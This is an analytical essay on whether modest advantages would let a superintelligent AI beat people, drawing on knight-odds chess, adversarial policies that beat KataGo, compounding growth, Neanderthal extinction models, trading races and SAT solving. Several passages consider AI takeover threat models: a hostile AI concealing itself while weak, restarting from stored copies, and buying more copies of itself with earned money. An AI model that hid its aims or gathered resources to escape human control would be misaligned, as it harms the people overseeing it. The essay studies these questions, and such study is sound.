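Benjamin, Caruana, Nakamura and Xiong are grandmasters, and Caruana and Nakamura each ranked second in the world when they lost at knight odds. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes Nakamura's 14–2 defeat. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reported Benjamin's and Caruana's results in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum thread with Uri Blass and others. Another thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, covers Nakamura's match at rook odds. Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, which is even faster.

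Time to think helped the humans a great deal. Benjamin had an hour for each game and won his match against Leela, which played "almost instantly" (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025).

The Jerusalem players had an average rating of 2166 and included no grandmasters. When they had 90 minutes each, Leela without its rook scored as well against them as a 2321-rated player would in ordinary games. In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it performed at 2909 with the same handicap. Leela moved at blitz speed in both settings, so the gap of about 600 points mostly reflects the humans' extra time. Kaufman gives these figures in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and estimates that a fair match with long thinking times would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

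The Jerusalem games also show small errors adding up. Every player who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent, as judged by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent. Kaufman describes Leela gradually reducing its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, then usually winning as the opponent made further small errors.

Even so, Leela lost when the handicap was large enough. Xiong won his match 20–14 in a public challenge that Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He was the only player to come out ahead, although several other grandmasters tried. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute on the clock.

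Chess can't show how large an advantage people would need to beat an AI in the real world. titotal grants that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but says the gap in resources could also be far larger than in chess, with the world's armies facing an AI that still relies on people for its electricity. One reader replied that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. If so, it could avoid a conflict while its disadvantage was that large.

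### Beating a stronger player through a blind spot

Elo ratings put every player on a single scale, so they can't represent a player who usually beats the champion but loses to beginners. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a Go program like this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97 percent of games at settings where KataGo is superhuman, but it loses to human amateurs.

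Their program, the *adversary*, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could use KataGo's neural network to predict replies but couldn't see the network's internal values. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It first learned to get KataGo to end the game too soon, which worked 99.9 percent of the time when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect.

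More computation didn't remove KataGo's weakness. The adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and the attack also worked against several other superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training, which stopped the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Another won 56 percent against the May 2024 version when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

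The researchers also tried two defences of their own. First, they trained KataGo through nine rounds, in each of which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The last adversary still won 42 percent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary won 81 percent when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The researchers then built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. An adversary beat it in 78 percent of games.

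The attacks are some of the skeptics' best evidence that a weaker side can win. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo had to have weak spots, because perfect play in Go is intractable. KataGo's mistakes are also far from independent. It loses to the same trick in game after game, so playing more rounds helps the attacker.

But the researchers needed more than skill at Go to find the trick. They could run KataGo as often as they liked, KataGo didn't learn from its defeats, and training the adversary took up to 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo had. People facing a hostile AI might have none of these advantages. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computing, and they suggest that a system that kept updating while its attackers learned might be harder to exploit. An AI that could predict well enough how particular people respond could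 also use the same method against them.

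## When do small advantages compound, and when do they fade?

Playing more rounds makes the better player more certain to finish ahead, but it doesn't make each win worth more. Suppose one firm earns an average of £6 million a year, its rival averages £5 million, and both pay everything out to their owners. After a century, the first firm has earned about £600 million and the second about £500 million, so the ratio is still about 1.2. The first firm's lead is more reliable than it was after one year because good and bad years have largely cancelled out.

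Now suppose the two firms start at the same size and reinvest their profits, but one grows by 6 percent a year and the other by 5 percent. Each year's profit adds to the capital that produces the next year's profit. The ratio of the faster-growing firm's size to the other's rises by about 0.95 percent a year (1.06/1.05).

| Years | Size of the faster firm relative to the slower |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
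| 50 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 114 |

The skeptics assume that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. Gwern replies that this overlooks compound growth, and gives the example of an investor whose edge of 1 percent a year is worth a billionaire's fortune. Gwern also cites research on human intelligence, which has little to do with any one day's decisions but correlates strongly with how people's lives turn out. That correlation probably reflects both repetition and compounding. Making slightly better choices every day helps through repetition, while good exam results compound if they lead to a better school and then to a better job.

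Advantages can also multiply within a single task. Gwern suggests that a scientist's output might be the product of motivation, intelligence, creativity and other factors. With ten such factors, someone who is 10 percent better at each produces about 2.6 times as much. But one serious weakness can cancel many strengths. An AI that is twice as good as a human chemist at nine stages of a project, but a thousandth as good at the tenth because it has no laboratory, produces only about half as much as the chemist.

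A small difference in growth takes a long time to make up for a poor start. If the faster firm begins with a thousandth of its rival's resources, it needs about 730 years to catch up at 6 percent growth against 5. At 50 percent against 5, it needs 19 years. Luck also matters. Suppose the two firms start equal and average 6 and 5 percent growth, but each firm's growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of ten percentage points a year. The faster firm is then ahead after a century only about 76 percent of the time. If a disaster halves its size in the first year, it needs 73 years at 6 percent against 5 to make up the loss.

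### Why most useful mutations disappear

Biologists have studied early luck in detail because every new mutation begins with a single carrier. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring on average than others in a population of constant size, an advantage biologists write as s = 0.01. In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how to calculate such a mutation's chance of survival. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains that he realised he could study the carriers separately from everyone else while they were still rare.

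In the simplest version, an ordinary individual has one surviving offspring on average, and the actual number varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution). It has no offspring at all 36.8 percent of the time. For a carrier of the mutation, that figure is 36.4 percent, so the advantage gives very little protection in the first generation. If π is the chance that a carrier's line lasts, the line dies out only if the line of every one of its offspring dies out, which gives

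1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π).

For small s, the solution is close to 2s, so a new mutation with a 1 percent advantage has about a 2 percent chance of lasting. Even with a 10 percent advantage, about 82 in 100 new mutations disappear by chance. Biologists call this rule Haldane's formula. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general form, in which the probability of lasting is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If a few lucky individuals have most of the offspring, the variance is high and a useful mutation is even more likely to disappear.

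A beneficial mutation's odds of lasting improve quickly as more individuals carry it. With a 1 percent advantage, 35 carriers have an even chance that at least one of their lines will last, and 100 carriers have an 86 percent chance. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* describes this as a shift from a random process to a nearly deterministic one. After that shift, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by about 1 percent a generation. In a haploid population, where each individual has one copy of every gene, the mutation takes about 920 generations to spread from 1 percent to 99 percent of the population.

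An AI with a small advantage and only one chance to use it would probably fail, as a single mutant with a small advantage would. But software can start with many copies. A hundred copies working on separate ventures would be more like a mutation that is already established, as long as their failures were independent. If they all had the same flaw, one bad surprise could make them all fail. The 1 percent advantage is also arbitrary, and a much larger one would make early failure less likely.

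### Did a small advantage end the Neanderthals?

Neanderthals lived in Europe for several hundred thousand years and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within thousands of years of modern humans' arrival. They seem to have lost to a slightly cleverer competitor. Mathematical models show that the difference could have been small, and in some of them Neanderthals disappear even if the two species were equally clever.

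Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, gives the two species the same birth rate and modern humans a slightly lower death rate. They compete for the same food and territory, so the total population can't keep growing. If β is the Neanderthals' death rate and d is the proportion by which the modern death rate is lower, the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans after t years is its starting value multiplied by

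e^(−βdt).

Flores assumes that people lived for 30 to 40 years and that the Neanderthals took 5,000 to 10,000 years to go extinct, and finds that their death rate and modern humans' had to differ by only 0.3 to 0.8 percent. This is too low for a full replacement, because Flores's extinction time is the time in which the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans falls by a factor of about 2.7. Going from equal numbers to one Neanderthal for every hundred modern humans in the same period would require a difference of about 1.4 to 3.7 percent. That is still small, but the model isn't evidence that modern humans had an advantage, because Flores assumes that the difference existed and calculates its size from how long the extinction took.

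Neanderthal numbers could also have fallen without any competitor. In *Living on the edge* (2019), Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues simulated a population of 35,000 Neanderthal women using birth and death rates from hunter-gatherers and great apes. When they lowered the fertility of women under about 20 by 2.7 percent, the population died out in roughly 10,000 years on average. Lowering infant survival by 0.4 percent had a similar effect. They counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000, so a decline over 10,000 years meant a compounding loss of about half a percent per generation. However, the simulated population was precarious to begin with, and died out about a quarter of the time even with no reduction in fertility.

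*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) describes a simulation in which neither Neanderthals nor modern humans have an advantage. At each step, a randomly chosen band of hunter-gatherers dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region usually takes its place, whichever species it belongs to. Occasionally, a band of modern humans from Africa takes a vacant place in Europe. Modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually, however rarely they migrate, because more of them will arrive if those in Europe die out, while Neanderthals can't return once they are extinct.

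The time this takes fits the archaeological record under a wide range of assumptions. For a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, Kolodny and Feldman would reject their model only if a typical territory passed from one band to another less than once in about 500 years. When they modeled migration in both directions, the species with the larger starting population had a more than proportional advantage. With twice as many bands, it was nearly four times as likely as the other species to take over.

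Kolodny and Feldman argue that chance can outweigh a small advantage in a small population, though they don't deny that Neanderthals and modern humans differed in ways that affected survival. For the two species as a whole, they put the threshold below which chance dominates at an advantage of about 0.01 percent. Where only hundreds or thousands of individuals were in contact, they think it might have been as high as 1 percent.

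Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, argue that modern humans had an advantage. They simulated a line of 50 Neanderthal bands followed by 50 modern human bands. When a band at the border dies out, its neighbours compete for the vacant place, so the border moves back and forth like a player's money in gambler's ruin. By the gambler's ruin formula, a species that wins 51 percent of these contests has an 88 percent chance of taking the whole line, and one that wins 52 percent has a 98 percent chance.

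Their main objection to the neutral model is that chance works too slowly. To fit the replacement into 10,000 years, each band in their simulation could last only four years on average if neither species had an advantage, which is too short to raise a child. If modern humans won 55 percent of the contests, a band could last 20 years. This result depends heavily on the number of bands, because the time chance needs grows with the square of that number. With 20 bands instead of 100, and no advantage for either species, each band could last 100 years on average.

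Another of their objections is harder to answer. If modern humans could settle in Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals couldn't settle in modern human territory, that may itself have been an advantage. A larger starting population could have been one too. Shultz and colleagues also found that when neither group had an advantage, Neanderthals usually pushed deep into modern human territory before they disappeared, but archaeologists have found no Neanderthal fossils or tools in Africa.

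None of this shows that the advantage was intelligence. Shultz and colleagues define fitness as the rate at which a group reproduces, whatever the cause, and say that Neanderthals could have been equally or more sophisticated thinkers and still have lost. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* argues that the weaknesses of small populations might have been enough to cause their extinction, even if the two species never competed for the same habitats. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes how small groups of immigrants could have repeatedly arrived and interbred with the Neanderthals until little distinct Neanderthal ancestry remained.

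Judging by the models, an advantage of a percent or two could have decided the outcome over thousands of years. In the same models, a side with large reserves can win without being better at anything, because it can survive repeated failures. People currently have the larger reserves, but an AI that could restart from stored copies after every failure would have some of the same protection.

### Small edges in financial markets

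Investors depend on both repetition and compounding. Repetition makes their results more reliable, as described by a formula that Richard Grinold published in 1989 and called the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets per year).

Skill here is the correlation between an investor's forecasts and what happens. The information ratio is the investor's average return above the market divided by the typical year-to-year variation in that extra return. An investor with a ratio of 1 beats the market in about five years out of six.

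*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) quotes Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time and that "you can make billions that way." On even-money bets, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.015 between forecasts and outcomes. An investor with this skill who makes 100 independent bets a year has an information ratio of 0.15 and beats the market in 56 percent of years. With 10,000 bets, the ratio rises to 1.5 and the investor beats the market in 93 percent of years. An investor who is right 60 percent of the time needs only 56 bets a year to match that result.

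The formula does not account for how much money the investor can invest. A fund that reinvests its profits can grow exponentially while it is small, but eventually its own purchases push prices up before it has finished buying. The edge that earned 20 percent on £10 million may earn almost nothing extra on £100 billion.

High-speed trading shows how a tiny edge can bring in a lot of money without compounding much. When the price of an asset changes on one exchange, offers to trade at the old price remain open elsewhere for a moment. Fast traders race to take those offers, while the people who made them race to cancel. Ordinary market data leaves out the attempts that arrive too late, so Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that traders sent to or received from the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies. Their data covered 43 days in 2015 and contained about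 2.2 billion messages.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, or roughly £1,000 a day for each company's shares. Races made up about 22 percent of the trading volume in those shares. They estimate that the races were worth £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

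Six firms won 82 percent of the races, and the top three won 55 percent. These shares don't establish that the leaders were pulling away, because the top three also accounted for 66 percent of the losses. They entered far more races than anyone else and often lost to one another. In about 4 percent of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers gave the win to a message that had arrived slightly later.

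A firm that wins a race can't use the £2 to make the next race worth £4, because the prize depends on how many shares are on offer at the old price. It can spend its winnings on faster equipment, but so can its rivals, and much of that spending has only kept firms level with one another. Within about a decade, traders went from measuring their speed in thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths.

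### What could stop an AI's lead from growing?

An advantage compounds only while a larger stake keeps earning a similar rate of return. In Naam's model of AI design, each generation adds a smaller improvement than the last, so the total gain levels off. An AI that improved itself might reach that limit, but it could also grow by earning money and paying for more copies of itself to do ordinary work. The market for such work is far larger than the prize money in trading races, so this growth could last much longer. It would slow as the copies took the best-paid jobs and drove down pay for the rest, or when chips or electricity ran short.

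Imitation limits a lead in a different way. Suppose the leading developer's AI doubles on some measure of ability every year, and a rival reaches each level six months later. Both improve exponentially, but the leader stays ahead by a constant factor of √2, or about 1.4. If the rival cuts the delay to three months, the factor falls to about 1.2. The factor grows only if the delay gets longer, which could happen if the leader's AI speeds up the developer's own research and competitors can't get an equally good AI.

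Imitation among developers doesn't help unaided people much. A company can train a model similar to its rival's, or hire the people who built it, but nobody can copy a model's abilities into a human brain. If every developer caught up within months, no single AI would get far ahead of the others, but all of them could still move further ahead of people. Similarly, the fastest trading firms compete with each other in races to trade first, but most of their gains in those races come from slower traders.

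Rivals can also work together against the leader. Smaller firms may merge, and countries form alliances against a neighbour that is growing too strong. People could do the same against an AI if they noticed its growth in time. If the AI's resources grew by 6 percent a year and theirs by 5, they would have generations to notice. If it started with a thousandth of their resources and grew by 50 percent a year instead, it would still have only about 3.5 percent as much as they do after ten years, but it would catch up nine years later.

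Regulators can sometimes remove the value of an edge. Aquilina and colleagues discuss frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together, so that arriving a few millionths of a second early brings no benefit. They estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent, but note that the firms that profit from the races have a strong incentive to keep the present rules. The change would not affect other edges, such as Renaissance's ability to forecast prices slightly better than chance. An exchange can impose such a rule because traders need its permission to trade there. People have similar power over an AI while it depends on them for computers and electricity.

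## Are the problems that matter the hardest ones?

The skeptics' argument starts from the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse. Even if that is true, the agent may not find those tasks hard, because NP-hardness describes only the worst case. For a driver planning the shortest route through a list of stops, for example, the theory doesn't identify which lists are hardest or show how often the driver will get one of them.

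Only an infinite family of problem instances can be NP-hard, whereas an agent has to deal with particular instances. Complexity theory can't assign a difficulty to a single instance, because a program that only prints the correct answer solves it quickly.

A cartoon in Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook shows an employee telling his boss that he can't find a fast method for a problem, but neither can a crowd of famous computer scientists. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow says the cartoon implied that people should give up on a problem once they had proved it NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). He now treats such a proof as a reason to try other approaches, because software can often solve practical instances or come close.

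### How a solver learns from dead ends

The clearest example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, compares the variables to switches. In 3-SAT, each rule, or *clause*, names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Ten switches can be set in about a thousand ways, and a few hundred in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

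Many practical questions fit this form. To check a chip design, for instance, engineers can write a formula that has a solution only if the chip can give a wrong answer, and then run a solver on it. Suppose that a long formula includes these three rules:

- If A and B are on, C must be on.
- If B and C are on, D must be on.
- If A and C are on, D must be off.

(Each one is a clause in disguise. The top one, for example, requires A to be off, B to be off or C to be on.)

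The solver turns A on, sets forty unrelated switches, and then turns B on. The rules now force C on and require D to be both on and off. A simple solver turns B off. If it later has to change some of the forty switches, it may try B again and reach the same contradiction, up to a trillion times in all.

A modern solver traces the contradiction back through the rules that produced it and finds that only A and B caused it. It adds a new rule that A and B can't both be on, which excludes a quarter of all possible settings. It then goes straight back to the point where it had set A, and turns B off. Programmers call this *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced it in the GRASP solver in 1996. In 2001 a Princeton team released a much faster solver, Chaff, which concentrated on the variables in recent contradictions.

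Industrial formulas suit this technique because engineers build chips and programs from parts that interact at only a few points. A contradiction therefore tends to involve few variables, so the solver learns a short rule from it. Short rules exclude more settings than long ones, with a rule about two variables excluding a quarter of all settings and a rule about thirty only one in a billion. Gwern notes that solvers can handle planning problems with millions of variables and clauses, and that people routinely use them in computer security and theorem proving.

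CDCL solvers also have known weaknesses. The time they take to prove that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes grows exponentially with n, if the formula's only variables are one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. A child can see the answer by counting, so an instance that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

### Where the hard formulas are

In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque generated random 3-SAT formulas and measured how much work a solver did on each. The work depended mainly on the number of clauses per variable. It was small when this ratio was low, rose to a sharp peak, and fell again when the ratio was high. For large formulas, the peak is near 4.26 clauses per variable.

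A short calculation helps explain the peak. A random setting of the variables breaks a given clause only if all three variables in the clause have the wrong value, which happens one time in eight. A random formula with 100 variables and m clauses therefore has an average of 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions.

| Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions with 100 variables | What the solver meets |
|---|---|---|
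| 3 | 5 trillion | Almost every formula has many solutions, so the solver soon finds one |
| 4.26 | 250,000 | Some formulas have solutions and others have none |
| 6 | 0.00002 | Almost no formula has a solution, and contradictions appear after fewer choices |

The average in the middle row is misleading because a few formulas have an enormous number of solutions and many have none. Near the peak, the solver often must set many variables before it detects that an early choice was wrong.

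Better methods have helped even near the peak. In 2002 the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina adapted ideas from the study of disordered materials to solve very large random formulas just below the peak. Their method finds solutions but can't prove that a formula has none, and proving that is still hard for large random formulas.

Formulas from industry are very different from random ones. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described *backdoors*, small sets of variables that, once set correctly, let a simple procedure work out all the others. One logistics formula with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of only 12, which have 4,096 possible settings. The backdoor isn't known in advance, and there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables, so the solver uses heuristics to find influential ones and restarts often to avoid getting stuck after an unlucky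 early choice.

### An exact tour of 85,900 cities

The *simplex method* is another technique that usually runs far faster than its worst case. It solves linear programs, such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make from limited supplies. The limits define a solid shape in many dimensions, and one of its corners is a best plan. The method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan each time, until no neighbouring corner is better.

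In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems that make the simplex method visit all 2ⁿ corners of a distorted n-dimensional cube. With 50 variables, that is about 10¹⁵ corners. Yet on problems from business and engineering, the number of moves between corners is usually only a few times the number of constraints.

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation that they called *smoothed analysis*. An opponent picks the worst possible problem, and then small random errors change its numbers slightly. If T is the running time, x the opponent's problem, g the random noise and σ its size, the smoothed running time is

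maxₓ E[T(x + σg)],

where E is the average over the noise. Without noise, this is the ordinary worst case. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. The Klee–Minty problems depend on exact numbers, and real costs and measurements are rarely exact.

This explanation doesn't extend to every hard problem. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time even without noise, but René Beier and Berthold Vöcking later showed that similar noise would not make it easy to find the shortest travelling salesman tour, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

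Even so, people have found the shortest tour in cases with far too many routes to check one by one. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues solved an instance with 85,900 "cities", which were points on a computer chip that a laser had to visit. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits.

The researchers had a very good tour and needed to prove that no other was shorter. A tour uses two legs at every city, so its length must be at least half the total of the two shortest legs at each city, added up over all the cities. This gives a crude lower limit. A linear program gives a better one, and the researchers raised it by adding constraints that every real tour satisfies. Where that stalled, they split the problem into cases. Once the limit reached the length of their tour, they knew that no tour could be shorter. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many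 machines.

Finding a tour close to the shortest takes much less effort than finding the shortest one. Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. On a 100-mile delivery round, an error of that size would be about 250 feet.

These successes weaken the claim that an agent can solve hard problems only at small sizes. But they also limit what a superintelligence could gain. If ordinary software already finds a tour within 0.05 percent of the best, a superintelligence could not shorten it by more than 0.05 percent. Anyone can also run that software. A large lead over people would have to come from problems where existing methods still fall well short of the best answer, such as designing drugs or finding proofs.

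### A limit that turned out not to exist

P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, but it would still allow one whose running time grows as 2 to the power √n, where n is the number of variables. With 10,000 variables, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for trying every assignment. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the stronger *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which rules out such methods too. Under ETH, every method for 3-SAT takes at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. Many other results about the difficulty of problems depend on ETH or on a still stronger version, SETH.

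The evidence for such conjectures was mostly that people had tried and failed to refute them. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an old draft about P ≠ NP and two other conjectures of this kind. The draft describes the many failed attempts to find faster methods as worth noting, but not as mathematical evidence.

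The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was refuted in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT on 16 October, without human input, using 14 million tokens of output (roughly ten million words). OpenAI announced its own model's refutation ten days later. Both methods also count a formula's solutions, which is harder than finding one. Both companies produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

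For people who expect AI to outdo humans, this is a striking case. Skeptics say that machines and people face the same limits, but people had wrongly believed in this limit for 27 years, and AI systems discovered the mistake. The new methods were of no practical use, though. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the main part of the running time of OpenAI's method as 2 to the power of a constant times

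n × log log n / √(log n).

Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, so the method is faster only when the constant times log log n / √(log n) is below 1. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, this factor is 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.97 for a million. It falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, about 10⁷⁷.

The actual method helps only on far larger formulas. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the method stops trying every combination. The version with the best running time needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. A simpler version needs at least 2 to the power of ten billion variables. OpenAI's method would therefore try every combination on any formula that a computer could store.

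That makes it much slower than earlier methods. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that an algorithm from 1985 solves 3-SAT in about 1.618ⁿ steps, times the length of the formula. With 100 variables, 1.618ⁿ is about 1.6 billion times smaller than 2ⁿ.

The refutation doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem even in theory. Fortnow says that the best exact method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. One simple translation has a variable for each city in each position on the tour, so 50 cities need at least 2,500 variables. A modest reduction from 2²⁵⁰⁰ steps would still leave far more than the 2⁵⁰ or so that the existing method takes.

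People also soon understood the idea. According to 许, Impagliazzo called OpenAI's initial version completely unreadable. He joined Paturi and Ryan Williams in preparing a clearer one. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the main ideas.

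A skeptic who had cited ETH as a barrier to superintelligence would have been wrong about the mathematics, but the error would have made no difference at practical sizes. Even if ETH had been true, it wouldn't have been much of a barrier, because it didn't specify the constant c in its lower bound of 2^(cn) steps for a formula with n variables. If c were 0.001, a formula with 10,000 variables might take only about 2¹⁰ (roughly a thousand) steps. An asymptotic result doesn't establish how hard a problem is at a particular size unless it comes with actual numbers for that size.

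Experts have also underestimated limits. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that two n-by-n tables of numbers could be multiplied in close to n² steps. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the true exponent is 9/4. So AI has removed one supposed limit and established another, and neither result is much evidence about who would win a conflict.

### What would P = NP still add?

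In 2022, Fortnow described a future he called "Optiland", in which people would get most of the benefits of P = NP without losing the codes that protect their data. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that the world is running out of real problems that still need P = NP, and asks what it would let us do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do. He also expects no version of the ETH algorithm to ever beat CDCL in practice.

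Fortnow's main example is mathematics. Finding a formal proof of limited length is an NP problem, since a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems in 2000, theorists joked that a proof of P = NP would win all seven prizes, because it would also lead to proofs for the other six. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was still a long way from filling in the details of his papers. By November 2026, AI was finding proofs of major theorems, without any general method for solving NP problems.

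This weakens Myhrvold's argument that hard mathematics will always leave work for clever people. The hardness results are as valid as they were in 2018, but they never showed that the theorems people care about would be among the hard cases. Aaronson had said years earlier that mathematicians mostly ask questions that arise within some larger explanation, and that such questions are much more likely than arbitrary ones to have answers people can find.

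Natural selection can also favour easy instances of a hard problem. Protein folding is one of Naam's examples of a hard problem. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models, but a protein that took too long to fold would be useless to a cell, so evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can predict many of their shapes by learning from known examples.

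### When hard instances do turn up

Practical problems may seem easy partly because people avoid the hard ones, so Fortnow's view doesn't answer every skeptical argument. Aaronson points out that we often abandon a line of thought, without noticing, when it seems to need a hopeless search. An AI that tried the problems people had given up on would meet more hard instances than our experience suggests. It might solve some of them, but the success of existing solvers is little evidence that it would.

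Aaronson also says that demanding the best possible answer often leads to the hard instances. The peak in random 3-SAT suggests why. Suppose a driver's shortest route is 100 miles. It is easy to find a route under 150 miles, and it may be easy to prove that no route is under 50. It is hard to decide whether a route exists under a limit close to 100, where the answer changes from yes to no. Firms that compete on cost push one another towards such limits.

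A competitor doesn't need to find the optimal solution, just a better one than its rivals find. Optimality is essential only for tasks that don't allow approximation, such as proving that a reactor's control system can never fail.

Opponents can also create hard instances on purpose. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, usually makes about 28 million comparisons to sort a million items. Gwern notes that an attacker can force its worst case, which takes about 500 billion comparisons and could bring a website to a halt. Programmers can defend against this by having the method choose at random which items to compare the others with, so the attacker can't prepare a bad list in advance. A stronger attack is to generate problems that are hard for every known method, as cryptographers do when they design codes.

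An opponent can make a problem deliberately hard only if they control the instance to be solved. Nobody arranges a virus's proteins to defeat a drug designer's solver, or sets the distances between towns to make a delivery firm's routes hard to plan. Deliberate hardness matters mainly in conflicts, where a person or an AI can choose what problem the other side has to solve.

Solvers have the most trouble with planning against other agents. A delivery plan is one list of stops, but a plan for a conflict must include a response to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has six possible replies at each of ten steps, the plan has to cover about 60 million sequences. Even checking such a plan can be slow, so many of these problems are probably harder than anything in NP. Solvers for formulas that include an opponent's choices lag far behind ordinary SAT solvers.

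CDCL also depends on the rules staying the same. Once the solver learns that A and B can't both be on, that stays true for the rest of the search. A general who learns that an enemy never attacks at night can't be so sure, because the enemy may notice and change its habits. KataGo's developer had the same problem after improving the program against the ring attack, because researchers then trained new adversaries that could beat it.

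Computational limits would also make it hard for people to plan against an AI, and Go programs beat people without computing perfect play. But those programs learned a game with fixed rules and a record of every move, and they could practise against themselves millions of times. An AI would have much less to practise on for a political or military conflict, so its lead over people could be smaller there than at Go.

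## Can a hard problem be avoided by restating it?

Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. This is a theorem, so no amount of intelligence will produce a comparison method that beats it. But an examiner with a million whole-number marks from 0 to 100 doesn't need to compare them. She can count in one pass how many candidates got each mark, then write out the sorted list from the 101 totals. Gwern uses this kind of sorting to show that a limit on a general method may not apply to a more specific task.

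A *reformulation* restates a problem in a way that reveals a short solution. If AI were much better than people at finding reformulations, it could solve problems that people couldn't, even where a thousand times more computing power would increase the largest problem size it could handle by only a few units.

### Dominoes on a damaged chessboard

The philosopher Max Black posed a famous example in 1946. A chessboard has two diagonally opposite corners removed, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board if each covers two adjacent squares?

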